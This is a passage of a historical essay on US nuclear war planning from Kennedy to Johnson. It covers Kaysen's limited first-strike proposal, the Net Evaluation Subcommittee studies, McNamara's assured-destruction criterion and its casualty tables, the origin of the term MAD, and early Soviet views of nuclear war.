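The order of events also makes it hard to isolate the briefing's effect. On 7 July, two weeks before the briefing, Bundy had warned Kennedy that the war plan was dangerously rigid. The weekend after the briefing, Kennedy received a paper by Schelling, who argued that nuclear weapons in Europe should serve to make the Soviets see a greater risk of general war, not to win a campaign. Bundy noted that the paper made a "deep impression". On 25 July Kennedy warned on television that a misunderstanding could cause more devastation in several hours than all the wars in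 history. In the same speech he refused to be driven out of Berlin, asked for more military spending and called up 150,000 reservists. The briefing may have made his warning stronger, but it did not persuade him to avoid all risk of war.

### A smaller first strike

The scale of the SIOP horrified Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on Bundy's staff, and he sketched a different first strike in response. The Joint Chiefs had estimated in June that the alert force alone would kill about 80 million Soviet citizens and the full force 108 million, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). The full attack would also kill about 4 million people in eastern Europe, 2.6 million of them in Poland. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, dated 5 September 1961, Kaysen asked whether such an attack would be an appropriate next step if Soviet troops repulsed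 three Western divisions on the German border, and whether the president would be ready to take it.

Kaysen's alternative was a raid on the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States. He counted 88 targets, compared with 1,077 in the SIOP: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases and 16 aiming points at missile sites. The staging bases could be hit an hour later, which left 62 targets for the first wave. Forty-one bombers could cover these if 21 of them each hit two neighbouring targets. If a quarter of the bombers were lost on the way, 55 would have to enter Soviet airspace. They would fly in low at scattered points and drop their first bombs within 15 minutes of each other.

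He thought the raid might kill between 500,000 and 1 million Soviet citizens. The United States would hold back most of its forces, threaten Soviet cities with them and offer terms. The hope was that Soviet leaders, with their own cities still standing, would not fire any weapons they had left at American cities.

Kaysen warned that if that hope failed, a few megatons on American cities could kill between 5 and 13 million people, because a small number of large weapons could virtually wipe out New York and Chicago. "In thermonuclear warfare," he wrote, "people are easy to kill." He put the whole Soviet force at between 1,000 and 2,000 megatons, so even if the raid destroyed 99 per cent of it, the remainder could do that much damage.

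General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military adviser, gave Kennedy a summary of the study on 19 September. According to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001), Taylor then sent the military a list of questions that reflected Kennedy's concerns: whether an attack could spare cities, China or the eastern European states, whether a limited first strike was feasible, and what would follow a false alarm.

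The next day Kennedy met Thomas Power, the commander of SAC. Power recommended striking first if general war became inevitable. Kennedy did not comment, but he asked how quickly the Soviets could launch their missiles. The answer came a week later. A fuelled missile with its crew on alert would take 5 to 10 minutes to launch, and one on routine standby would take up to three hours. In October General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the existing war plan as "far better than anything previously in existence". He argued that there was little room for flexibility until more forces could survive an attack. This left Kennedy with no military alternative to a massive attack.

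Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that the administration "strongly considered" a first strike in 1961. Burr says that Kennedy and key officials briefly considered proposals for one in case the Berlin crisis turned violent, but that Kennedy was more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons. Burr's description fits the surviving papers better, because they record Kennedy asking whether a first strike could work but contain no order to prepare one. However, the official record of the meeting with Power is short and does not mention Kaysen's plan, so it can't show what Kennedy thought of the plan.

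Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October. Four days later, Gilpatric gave a speech that Kennedy had approved about the size of the American nuclear force. He said that any enemy move that led the United States to use it would be "an act of self-destruction".

### Cuba, October 1962

The United States still had a large nuclear advantage when it discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. It had about 2,000 bombers and more than 200 intercontinental missiles, while the Soviet Union had about 135 long-range bombers and only a few unreliable missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil. Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff at the time, later claimed that the United States could have obliterated the Soviet Union with no more than the Strategic Air Command's normal losses, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uncovering the Real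 Dr. Strangeloves* (1995).

The NESC's 1962 report, finished about two months before the crisis, gave some support to such confidence. It described a North Vietnamese invasion of South Vietnam and Laos in 1965 that grew into a general war with China and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union struck preemptively in one version, and the United States did in the other. Both wars opened with strikes on nuclear forces and ended with massive attacks on cities. Millions died on each side, but the NESC staff found that in both versions "the net balance … would favor the US".

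Kennedy did not act as if that balance would protect him, and he chose a naval blockade over an air strike. According to the New York Review of Books, bombing might have missed some of the missiles, and the Soviet Union might have responded with those or in Berlin, where it had the stronger forces. *Promise and Power* (Shapley, 2013) records that McNamara privately decided during the crisis that even one Soviet warhead from Cuba on an American city would be unacceptable.

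McNamara's threshold makes it harder to credit the studies with Kennedy's restraint. If even one warhead was too many, the government did not need a staff to calculate the effect of several hundred. In Big Think's *Where does diplomacy fail, and when does force take over?*, Sorensen recalled that Kennedy more than once called war total folly in the nuclear age. Sorensen did not attribute this view to any briefing.

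Fear of losing control also mattered. SAC went to DEFCON 2, one step below readiness for general war. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* says that neither leader wanted war, but both saw how accidents and miscalculation could cause one and so had a reason to settle. This is closer to Schelling's slope than to Nye's crystal ball. The leaders had to believe that the other side or their own forces might make a mistake, and no net evaluation had estimated the chance of that.

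At a taped meeting on the defence budget on 5 December 1962, which Coleman transcribes in *Meeting on the Defense Budget*, Kennedy said that Soviet missiles might be in hardened sites or on submarines, so the United States could not carry out a first strike without suffering "an inordinate amount of damage". He concluded that the weapons were "only good for deterring" and wondered why the country was building so many. But he also said that one of their purposes was to attack the Russians if the Russians seemed about to attack, so he had not given up preemption entirely.

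Kennedy attributes the point about damage to "the Secretary's position", meaning McNamara's, and does not mention the NESC. McNamara had heard the subcommittee's briefings and commissioned studies from its staff, so its work could have reached Kennedy through him, but the tape doesn't show that it did.

Paul Nitze, a Pentagon official who advised Kennedy through the Berlin and Cuban missile crises, saw the same danger as Kennedy but disagreed about what to do next. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, he came away believing that American military strength mattered more.

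### Ten wars that the United States could not escape

The president's directive for 1963 called for a study of a series of general wars, with emphasis on the damage the United States would suffer. The staff's presentation survives as the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963). It describes two hypothetical wars beginning on 1 July of each year from 1964 to 1968, one started by the Soviet Union and the other by the United States.

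The staff kept each side's strategy, targeting, state of alert and amount of warning the same throughout, and varied only the forces and their performance. Unlike the earlier annual reports, this one could therefore show how another year of Soviet missile production would affect American losses.

Both sides began each war on high alert, with American forces at DEFCON 2 for three days. American planners knew the location of at least 90 per cent of Soviet intercontinental missile sites. Each side waited to fire its missiles until a weapon had exploded on its own territory, rather than firing on radar warning alone. After the staff had worked out which weapons arrived, a military computing centre calculated the deaths and industrial damage.

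| War | Soviet weapons landing on the United States | Megatons | American dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964, Soviet Union strikes first | 409 | 2,584 | 93 million |
| 1964, United States strikes first | 108 | 662 | 63 million |
| 1968, United States strikes first with greatly improved forces and defences | 106 | 950 | 51 million |

In the hypothetical 1964 war, a US first strike cut the explosive power that landed on the United States by about three-quarters but cut American deaths by only about a third. Each Soviet megaton killed about 36,000 Americans without a US first strike and about 95,000 with one, because Soviet planners retaliated by aiming their remaining weapons at cities, and the first few weapons on the largest cities kill the most people. Kaysen had made the same point about New York and Chicago on a smaller scale.

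Projected American deaths in a war started by the Soviet Union rose from 93 million in 1964 to 134 million in 1968, as Soviet weapons became more powerful and accurate. Projected Soviet deaths were about 140 million in every war, whichever side started it.

The last row of the table comes from an extra war game the staff ran to see whether much more spending would help. They gave the United States enough missiles to destroy 99 per cent of the known Soviet missiles in unprotected sites and 98 per cent of those in hardened ones. They added air defences that let only 5 per cent of Soviet bombs and air-launched missiles through, missile defences for 23 cities, and blast shelters in those cities for 34 million people. The 51 million deaths came from weapons on submarines, missiles the Americans had not located, and the few weapons that escaped destruction or got past the defences. Another official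 analysis, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, found that 1,950 Minuteman missiles and $80 billion of additional defences could not keep American casualties below about 30 million.

The staff concluded in 1963 that neither country could emerge from a full nuclear exchange without very severe damage and high casualties, whichever attacked first. This was a sharp change from the favourable net balance of 1962, partly because the staff judged the outcome by a different measure. In 1962 they had emphasised which side would have the stronger military position afterwards. In 1963 their directive told them to concentrate on damage, though they still found that the United States would have the larger remaining force in every case.

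The study called for new offensive and defensive weapons beyond those already planned, and did not recommend that the country accept its vulnerability. According to the study, an effective nationwide missile defence would do more to change the outcome than any other single development.

### Stalemate

Air Force General Leon Johnson, who directed the staff, briefed the National Security Council on 12 September 1963. Bundy had already sent Kennedy the main conclusions and some questions to ask. The State Department printed the record of the discussion in its *Foreign Relations of the United States* series, and the National Security Archive summarises it.

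Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate" and that preemption no longer offered an advantage. In the study's two hypothetical wars set in 1964, far more Soviet citizens than Americans died, but even the better outcome included 63 million American deaths, which would have made any victory meaningless. Kennedy had said much the same in December, with fewer numbers, so the 1963 study probably confirmed his view rather than formed it. The confirmation still mattered because it came from a military staff that had reported a balance in America's favour a year earlier.

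Johnson concluded from the stalemate that "nuclear war is impossible if rational men control governments". Rusk was sceptical. He said that if both sides believed that neither would use nuclear weapons, one of them would be tempted to do something the other could not tolerate. For example, if Soviet leaders became certain that no American president would risk 63 million lives for West Berlin, they might seize the city, and a president who had never intended to fight might find that he could not accept its loss. This danger exists even if both governments understand what a nuclear war would do, because each may count on the other to avoid one.

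The SIOP still included an option to strike preemptively if the United States received clear warning of a Soviet attack. In November the NESC staff completed a study of how to end a nuclear war on acceptable terms while avoiding unnecessary damage. William Smith, the officer who had summarised Kaysen's proposal two years earlier, read a late draft and warned that some readers might object that it "makes the unreal seem possible".

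## How assured destruction became the American standard, 1961 to 1969

Presidents learned from the net evaluations how destructive a nuclear war would be. McNamara also needed studies to decide how many missiles and bombers to buy. When he took over the Pentagon in January 1961, the services had large requests and no agreed rule for how many weapons were enough. By the end of 1964 he had a rule based on how much of Soviet society American forces could destroy after a Soviet surprise attack.

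### A small force or a large one

The first advice McNamara heard was to buy a modest nuclear force that could survive an attack and then destroy Soviet cities. It came from the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which in December 1960 had finished WSEG-50, a study comparing the bombers and missiles that the services wanted for the coming decade. According to Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon*, the group's analysts briefed McNamara within days of his taking office. They doubted that either side could disarm the other once both had missiles in silos and submarines. The Navy liked the group's advice because its Polaris submarines were the hardest weapons to find.

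Two weeks later William Kaufmann, a political scientist at RAND, gave McNamara nearly the opposite advice. He wanted the United States to strike Soviet forces, spare Soviet cities and keep a reserve of weapons aimed at those cities, so that Soviet leaders would still have something to lose. This required many more weapons, and the Air Force owned most of them.

In September 1961 McNamara, in *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967*, rejected "minimum deterrence", by which he meant a force that could destroy Soviet cities but not hit back at Soviet forces. If deterrence failed, he wrote, such a force would do nothing to limit the damage. It would also make an American nuclear response to an attack on Europe less likely, and so weaken the protection of allies. He also rejected a full first-strike capability. The Soviet Union could defeat it at low cost by hiding missiles in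 submarines and silos, and might start an arms race rather than accept the threat.

### Cities make a better yardstick than silos

McNamara's target list came from the staff of the NESC. In March 1961 he had asked General Hickey to study what strategic weapons the United States needed, with alternative forces, aims and budgets. The preliminary report, in June, estimated the number of Soviet targets in later years. For 1967 it projected between 1,350 and 2,200 targets, including 200 aim points in cities, 150 bomber bases, 300 air defence targets and between 400 and 1,100 missile silos.

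That wide range made it hard to hold down the budget. The number of large cities was fixed, but the number of silos depended on Soviet decisions, some not yet made. If American forces had to target every Soviet missile, each new silo would be a reason to buy at least one more American missile.

The Air Force wanted 2,300 Minuteman missiles in silos by 1967, while McNamara proposed 900. Over five years the Air Force and Navy programmes would have cost about $10 billion more than his. McNamara told Kennedy that the extra spending would bring "strongly diminishing returns" because the added forces would destroy very little more.

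His own tables support him only in part, because the returns diminished sharply only if the main aim was to destroy cities. In 1967 either force would have destroyed the same share of Soviet urban industry, from 68 per cent if everything went badly to 84 per cent if everything went well. But if everything went badly, the larger force would have done much better against military targets. It would have destroyed 97 per cent of the unprotected intercontinental missile sites, compared with 43 per cent for McNamara's force, and 78 per cent of the support airfields, compared with 7 per cent.

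In his final report of December 1961, Hickey worked out the forces needed each year until 1971 for what the administration called controlled response. This meant fighting a nuclear war in stages while keeping a protected reserve for bargaining and for deterring attacks on American cities. Hickey's staff proposed an advanced Minuteman, a new Polaris missile, an improved Titan and several new aircraft. Charles Hitch, the Pentagon's comptroller and a former RAND economist, reviewed the report for McNamara. Hitch warned that the proposed forces had "varying degrees of first-strike capability", according to the National Security Archive. He also thought Hickey had exaggerated what controlled response required, and that programmes already under way would be satisfactory by 1964.

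### Sparing the cities, in public

McNamara nevertheless adopted Kaufmann's strategy as policy. He explained it in secret to NATO ministers in Athens in May 1962 and in public at the University of Michigan in June. He said the main American aim in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's forces, not its population. The policy became known as "no cities".

The counterforce strategy could work only if Soviet leaders held off attacking American cities while under nuclear attack themselves. McNamara's staff later estimated that American missiles could substantially reduce an attack on the cities if the Soviet Union waited an hour or more after its first blow before launching it. Bombers could contribute only if it waited eight hours. If Soviet planners fired at the cities immediately, most American counterforce strikes would hit empty silos and runways.

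The policy also gave the Air Force a strong argument for more missiles. Kaplan reports that by early 1963 McNamara had told the service to stop using the policy to justify its requests. McNamara now wanted a different measure of how many weapons were enough, though he had not given up the idea of hitting Soviet forces.

### Fifty-five million people

McNamara set out the new measure in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a memorandum to President Johnson dated 3 December 1964. He divided strategic forces by purpose. The first purpose was assured destruction, the ability to destroy the Soviet Union and China as viable societies even after a well-executed surprise attack, and the United States had to have this ability in full. All other strategic forces were for damage limitation.

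He conceded that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter. He thought it "reasonable to assume" that killing 25 per cent of the Soviet population, by his figure 55 million people, and destroying more than two-thirds of its industry would end the Soviet Union as a national society. He called this intolerable punishment for any industrialised nation.

McNamara offered no evidence about what Soviet leaders feared. During the Cuban crisis he had privately regarded one warhead on one American city as unacceptable, so he set a far higher threshold for the Soviet Union than for the United States. The figures also changed. Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, a colleague in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, later gave the requirement as destroying 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. In their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?*, which the Office of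 the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarises, they called it a "judgment" that McNamara had reached and that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted.

### What another warhead would destroy

McNamara's staff could calculate with more confidence how much damage a given number of warheads would do. The Department of Defense table below assumes that one-megaton warheads are aimed at Soviet cities to kill as many people as possible, and that a projected population of 240 million has little protection against fallout. The last column shows the additional deaths per additional warhead at each step.

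| Warheads delivered | Soviet dead | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Deaths per additional warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | 11% | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 million | 19% | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 million | 28% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 million | 39% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 45% | 79% | 37,500 |
| 1,600 | 118 million | 49% | 80% | 22,500 |

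The first hundred warheads would destroy half of Soviet industry, and the last four hundred would destroy another 1 per cent, because of how people and factories were distributed. The ten largest Soviet cities held about 8 per cent of the population but a quarter of industrial capacity, and the hundred largest held 24 per cent of the population and 64 per cent of industrial capacity. After hitting those, an attacker would need a separate warhead for each smaller place. Beyond about 850 warheads, the targets would be towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

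McNamara's threshold lies between the second and third rows. If deaths rise evenly from 200 warheads to 400, about 280 warheads would kill 55 million people and about 330 would kill a full quarter of the population. Either force would also destroy two-thirds of industry. With a complete Soviet programme of fallout shelters, 400 warheads would kill 51 million people, or 21 per cent, and killing a quarter would take about 560.

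As Wohlstetter had stressed, many weapons would be lost before they reached their targets. Allowing for these losses, McNamara's staff looked for forces that could attack about 150 cities containing a quarter of the population and two-thirds of industry. They found that 540 Minuteman missiles, 640 Polaris missiles, or 160 B-52 bombers with a new short-range missile could each do this alone. McNamara planned to have 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 656 Polaris missiles and about 600 B-52s in 1970.

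The existing force was already well past the threshold, so the threshold could not justify it. Even after a Soviet first strike, the authorised missiles alone could kill 105 million people and destroy 78 per cent of industry. But McNamara could use the curve to argue against enlarging the force. The services wanted 200 more Minuteman missiles, which would cost $1.3 billion over five years. On the curve, 105 million deaths correspond to about 1,100 warheads. Even if all 200 additional warheads arrived, they would kill fewer than 8 million more people and destroy about another 1 per cent of industry. The bombers, with about 600 weapons, would add 10 to 15 million deaths. McNamara used that result to argue against the Air Force's proposed new bomber, which would have cost between $8.9 billion and $11.5 billion.

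The flattening of the curve probably also helped to set the threshold. Destroying half the population would have required four or five times as many delivered warheads as destroying a quarter. Enthoven and Smith stressed the same flattening, with somewhat different numbers. In their figures, 100 warheads would destroy 15 per cent of the population and 59 per cent of industry, and 200 would destroy 21 and 72 per cent, so fewer than 200 would meet the lower end of their requirement. The standard marked the point where further destruction began to require many more warheads, and it was a guess that deterrence began at the same point.

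### The price of saving lives

Under McNamara's rule, the services could justify strategic missiles beyond those needed for assured destruction only if the extra missiles would limit damage to the United States. They could therefore still request more missiles on those grounds, unless damage limitation was also a bad investment.

Air Force Brigadier General Glenn Kent directed a large study of this question for the Pentagon's research chief in 1964. His team compared mixtures of shelters, missile defences, air defences and counterforce weapons, and asked what the Soviet Union would have to spend to cancel their effect. McNamara's December memorandum does not name Kent, but it uses the same method. It projects how many of 210 million Americans would die in a war in the 1970s at several levels of five-year spending.

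| Spending on damage limitation | Dead if cities are attacked at once | Dead if the attack on cities comes later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 163 million | 163 million |
| $5 billion | 120 million | 120 million |
| $10 billion | 118 million | 82 million |
| $20 billion | 96 million | 59 million |
| $30 billion | 78 million | 41 million |

The first $5 billion would buy fallout shelters for the whole population and save 43 million lives, at about $120 per life. No other measure on the list saved lives at close to that cost. If the government spent $30 billion but left out the shelters, 126 million people would die in an immediate attack on cities, more than if it bought only the shelters.

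McNamara then accounted for a Soviet response. If the United States had already spent $20 billion, enough for 54 per cent of Americans to survive, another $10 billion would raise survival to 62 per cent. The Soviet Union could cancel that gain with about 250 improved missiles, costing perhaps $6 billion. A further $10 billion of American spending would raise survival to 68 per cent, and the Soviet Union could cancel that gain with 200 missiles for about $5 billion. To assure the survival of 80 per cent, the United States would have to spend about four times as much as the Soviet Union spent to prevent it.

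The ratio gets worse because, as Kaysen had warned in 1961, even a few large weapons can do enormous damage. A hundred ten-megaton warheads would kill 88 million Americans, because Americans were more concentrated in big cities than Soviet citizens. The ten largest American cities held a quarter of the population.

A reasonable objection to this argument is that the United States might have afforded a ratio of two to one if it valued the lives enough, since American output was roughly twice Soviet output by the usual estimates of the time. McNamara also cautioned that the Soviet Union might not respond at all. But he thought it would, because "our damage limiting problem is their assured destruction problem". If American planners considered their ability to destroy Soviet society vital, he had to expect Soviet planners to value their ability to destroy American society just as highly.

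McNamara still supported defending Americans against nuclear attack. He asked Johnson for $400 million to continue work on Nike-X, the Army's missile defence, and he gave fallout shelters the highest priority. The administration had sent Congress a shelter programme three years in a row, but Congress had not passed it. Shelters, the cheapest form of damage limitation, failed for political reasons, and without them the expensive forms looked worse.

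By 1966 the estimated cost of a missile defence had become nearly equal to the cost of the Soviet response. McNamara's memorandum of that year, *Recommended FY68–72 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces*, estimated that a missile defence of 25 cities, with better air defences and shelters, would add about $10 billion to approved spending. The Soviet Union could offset it with 200 mobile missiles for about the same sum. A defence of 52 cities would add about $20 billion, and the Soviet Union would have to spend about as much to offset it. McNamara still refused to deploy Nike-X, citing its cost, its ineffectiveness and his uncertainty about how Moscow would respond.

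The Joint Chiefs took the dispute to Johnson in Austin on 6 December. According to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966), missile defence was one of five major issues that they and McNamara had failed to settle. The Chiefs thought it might save 30 to 50 million lives. Johnson eventually chose a compromise, and in September 1967 McNamara announced a light defence, mainly against China. In the same speech he explained why a heavy defence against the Soviet Union would only cause both sides to build more missiles.

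### The end of the net evaluations

Twenty days after sending the December 1964 memorandum, McNamara proposed that Johnson abolish the NESC. He argued that Pentagon offices such as the Joint Chiefs' Special Studies Group already did the same work better. The annual studies had been valuable in 1958, he wrote, but their contribution was now "marginal". Since the 1963 study had found a stalemate, another study might have added little.

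James Goodby, who had served on the subcommittee's staff, gave the National Security Archive a more complicated explanation. The 1964 report dealt with a military crisis in Western Europe. Its staff had interviewed American commanders there, including General William Quinn of the Seventh Army, who questioned whether allied troops in West Germany were in the right places to stop a Soviet attack. The report implied that defending Europe without nuclear weapons would be harder, and cost the allies more, than McNamara was claiming. Goodby remembered that McNamara became "visibly angry" at the briefing and called the next day for the subcommittee to be abolished. He thought McNamara disliked officers having an independent channel for sending their analysis to the White House.

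The anger is plausible, but the timing is doubtful. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Issues Regarding National Planning Raised by the 1964 NESC Report* (1965) says the Chiefs reviewed the report after a meeting with McNamara on 6 July 1964, more than five months before his proposal. Goodby may have been thinking of a later briefing, or confused two events after fifty years. Someone wrote by hand beside the paper's reference to the report that McNamara had the only copy.

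Johnson agreed to the proposal, and the formal order, LBJ Library's *NSAM # 327* (1965), followed on 18 March. The president's intelligence advisory board later suggested a new net evaluation. An official replied that existing studies were adequate, in a letter that the Office of the Historian has published.

The change affected what presidents heard about nuclear war. Eisenhower and Kennedy had been briefed on how a war would unfold, including the bombers, the fallout and the wrecked governments, by a staff that answered to the National Security Council. Johnson received estimates of death and destruction in McNamara's memoranda, as part of an argument about what to buy. The government closed that staff's office just as assured destruction became the standard. If studies restrained leaders by showing them what war would be like, that office had done this best.

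### What the missiles were aimed at

Assured destruction was never the war plan, as McNamara said in the same December memorandum. If deterrence failed, he wrote, firing the entire force at Soviet cities would not be the best use of it, because the damage added by each warhead fell quickly beyond about 400. The remaining weapons could be better used to destroy Soviet bombers and missiles before they took off. He pointed out that bombers attacking military targets would kill about as many people through fallout as they would by attacking the remaining cities.

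The purchases fit that plan better than the slogan. McNamara expected about 2,700 weapons on alert throughout the second half of the 1960s. He recommended a guidance system and a re-entry vehicle (which carries the warhead back through the atmosphere) that together would halve Minuteman II's average miss distance. That accuracy, which is not needed to hit a city, would give the missile a 90 per cent chance of destroying hardened targets. He also wanted a device that let one missile release three warheads at separate targets.

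In 1966 McNamara held the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles but planned to give 400 of them several independently aimed warheads each, and to put a new multiple-warhead missile, Poseidon, in 31 submarines. The number of warheads was therefore about to rise steeply, even though the ceiling on launchers held. He justified the extra warheads mainly as insurance against Soviet missile defences.

The actual war plan from August 1962 was SIOP-63. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) records its preparation. The plan followed the no-cities policy by separating attacks on Soviet forces from attacks on cities and allowing a president to withhold the latter. Its successors continued to target Soviet forces until planners added more limited options in the 1970s. McNamara's 1966 memorandum mentions in passing, for example, that the Hound Dog missiles carried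 by B-52s had a SIOP mission mainly against air defences and lesser airfields. McNamara told Congress each year how much of Soviet society the United States could destroy, but officers in Omaha assigned most of the weapons to military targets.

A Soviet planner had reason to judge the United States by its weapons rather than by the testimony. McNamara recognised that Moscow seemed to see American forces as a first-strike threat. He even described it as an advantage that American programmes could keep the Soviet Union from cheaply acquiring both a secure means of retaliation and an effective defence. He expected the Soviet Union to protect its ability to retaliate, but he was not trying to preserve that ability himself.

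### Analysis, money and Soviet missiles

The studies influenced McNamara. In 1962 he was promoting a strategy of attacking forces and sparing cities, but two years later he was using the destruction of cities to decide how large a nuclear force was enough. The calculations of diminishing returns and of the cost of defence were made in between, and he repeated arguments based on them for the rest of his time in office.

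Other evidence suggests the analysis often supported decisions McNamara would have made anyway. He had already made the argument from diminishing returns in a memorandum of September 1961, before the term "assured destruction" was in use. The share of Soviet industry that American forces had to be able to destroy later fell from two-thirds to a half, and the cost ratio of defence to offence fell from as much as four to one to about one to one. Neither change altered the number of Minuteman missiles or his opposition to a heavy missile defence.

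The need to control the budget explains more of this. A military service can always find another target, so a Secretary of Defense who wants to refuse a request needs a standard that does not grow with the enemy's forces. Kermit Gordon, Johnson's budget director, also saw how useful the standard was, and in December 1963 he used McNamara's own analysis against him. Gordon's *Additional adjustments in the Minuteman program* argued that the analysis cast doubt on the need for missiles beyond the 950 already approved, and proposed adjustments that would save $571 million in new budget authority.

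But McNamara also resisted cuts to the missile force. *November 27 Meeting on the DOD Budget* (Keeny, 1963) records that he had just turned down the Budget Bureau's proposal for a smaller Minuteman force. David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) describes an earlier discussion in which some of Kennedy's advisers thought 450 missiles would do as well as 950. McNamara agreed, but said that 950 was the lowest number he could take to Congress. A year after Gordon's memorandum, McNamara's staff calculated that assured destruction by Minuteman alone would require 950 launchers if the Soviets had missile defences and attacked the silos heavily. The match may be a coincidence, but it looks as though politics set the size of the force and McNamara then used analysis to defend it against calls for more missiles or fewer.

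Soviet missiles made assured destruction mutual, whatever doctrine Washington adopted. The United States estimated that the Soviet Union had about 235 to 265 intercontinental launchers in mid-1965. In 1964 McNamara expected it to have between 400 and 700 by the early 1970s, and in 1966 he expected between 660 and 1,000 by 1971. He estimated that even if the United States struck first in 1971, the Soviet Union could kill 28 per cent of Americans.

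The growth of the Soviet force does not explain why Washington responded as it did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff drew a different conclusion from the same build-up, and their official history of 1965 to 1968 shows them trying to preserve nuclear superiority, often without success. A Secretary of Defense who agreed with them could have responded with more Minuteman missiles and a large missile defence. The United States would then have spent far more to protect itself and would probably still have been vulnerable.

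The studies were only partly responsible for the policy of MAD, and they did not create the mutual vulnerability behind it. They persuaded McNamara that escaping vulnerability would cost too much, and gave him a way to tell the services when to stop adding weapons. They influenced doctrine mostly where it concerned budgets, and affected the war plan much less. By itself, that influence is little evidence about whether fear of war kept the peace.

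### How MAD got its name

McNamara's term was "assured destruction". Donald Brennan, a mathematician at the Hudson Institute, which Herman Kahn had helped to found, turned it into an insult, "MAD", most likely in 1971. His best-documented early use of "mutual assured destruction" is in an article in The New York Times on 24 May 1971, where he made a point of the acronym. Someone else may have added "mutual" to McNamara's phrase before that. Reference works often say that Brennan coined the full phrase in 1962, but that date is hard to believe, because McNamara was then promoting the no-cities policy and "assured destruction" became the Pentagon's standard only in the next two years.

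Brennan accepted that each country could destroy the other but objected to making this a goal. In *Foreign Affairs* in 1969 he had argued for missile defence, saying that the United States should care more about keeping Americans alive than about being able to kill Russians. In his argument from cost ratios, McNamara assumed that the Soviet Union would always pay to restore its threat. Brennan thought the two governments might instead agree to limit offensive missiles and build defences, and the Soviet Union was already building one around Moscow.

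Brennan also thought it wrong to design a system that would deliberately kill millions of civilians if it ever failed. Supporters of MAD could answer that an effective defence would threaten the other side's ability to retaliate, leading to more missiles and more fear of a first strike. Brennan's proposal required both governments to limit their missiles while building defences that would make cheating on those limits more rewarding. Instead, the two governments agreed to restrict defences in the ABM Treaty of 1972.

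## What Soviet leaders were told, 1954 to the 1980s

McNamara's staff could calculate what American warheads would do to Soviet cities, but the threat could deter an attack only if Soviet leaders expected similar destruction. This was hard for American officials to judge, because Soviet officials said in public that socialism would survive a nuclear war and kept their own studies secret. Some of the officers who made those studies described them after the Cold War.

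### The end of civilisation, and a retraction

Georgy Malenkov, who became premier when Stalin died in 1953, said in a speech on 12 March 1954 that a new world war fought with modern weapons would end world civilisation. This contradicted the party's position that such a war would destroy only capitalism.

Within weeks, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet nuclear programme, and several other leading scientists in the programme drafted an article with a similar warning. They wrote it after the United States tested a hydrogen bomb on 1 March that was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. They said that there was practically no defence against such weapons, and that exploding about a hundred of them could make life impossible over the whole Earth. The minister in charge of the programme sent the draft to Malenkov, Khrushchev and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav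 Molotov, on 1 April. The historian David Holloway describes the episode in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

The scientists' estimate was too pessimistic. In the American net evaluation four years later, a hypothetical war with about 8,700 megatons of explosions, far more than a hundred typical hydrogen bombs would produce, still left survivors in every country. The scientists' draft also cannot have caused Malenkov's speech, which came first, though he may already have heard their views.

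Malenkov's colleagues made him retreat, and in late April he took the orthodox position that a new war would bring down the capitalist system. At a Central Committee meeting in January 1955, Khrushchev attacked his original statement as theoretically mistaken and politically harmful. Molotov said that a communist should talk about preparing to destroy the bourgeoisie, not about the destruction of civilisation. Malenkov lost the premiership the next month. His rivals had other reasons to remove him, so the affair is poor evidence of what they believed about nuclear war. But it showed that it was risky for a Soviet politician to say publicly that nobody would win one.

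Khrushchev seems to have believed it himself. He told the Egyptian journalist Mohamed Heikal that when he became the party's First Secretary and learned all the facts about nuclear power, "I couldn't sleep for several days." He said he could sleep again once he was convinced that the weapons could never be used. This is Heikal's recollection, published in 1978, after Khrushchev's death. Khrushchev became First Secretary in September 1953, so if he described the timing correctly, he already held much the same view as Malenkov when he denounced Malenkov for it. In 1956 he told a party congress that war between the two systems was no longer inevitable.

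Khrushchev still took some risks after learning the facts. He hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956, and he later sent missiles to Cuba. Even a leader who is sure he will never use nuclear weapons can try to exploit other people's fear that he might.

### Missiles that had to be fired first

Most of what is known about the later Soviet studies comes from interviews conducted for the Pentagon between 1989 and 1994, mainly by John Hines, a former US Army officer. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) published the records for the contractor BDM in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. Those interviewed included Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990 and directed the writing of its top-secret strategy manual. Another was Vitalii Tsygichko, who from 1967 to 1977 ran a General Staff institute's department for modelling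 wars in Europe.

Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that under Khrushchev only 200 to 250 Soviet missiles could reach the United States, a figure that fits 1965 much better than 1961. Crews kept the missiles unfueled and needed five or six hours to fuel them, plus two or three more to attach the warheads. The Soviet Union therefore had little ability to retaliate after a surprise attack, and the General Staff planned to wait as long as possible but still fire first. It aimed the missiles at the biggest American cities to do the most damage with a small force.

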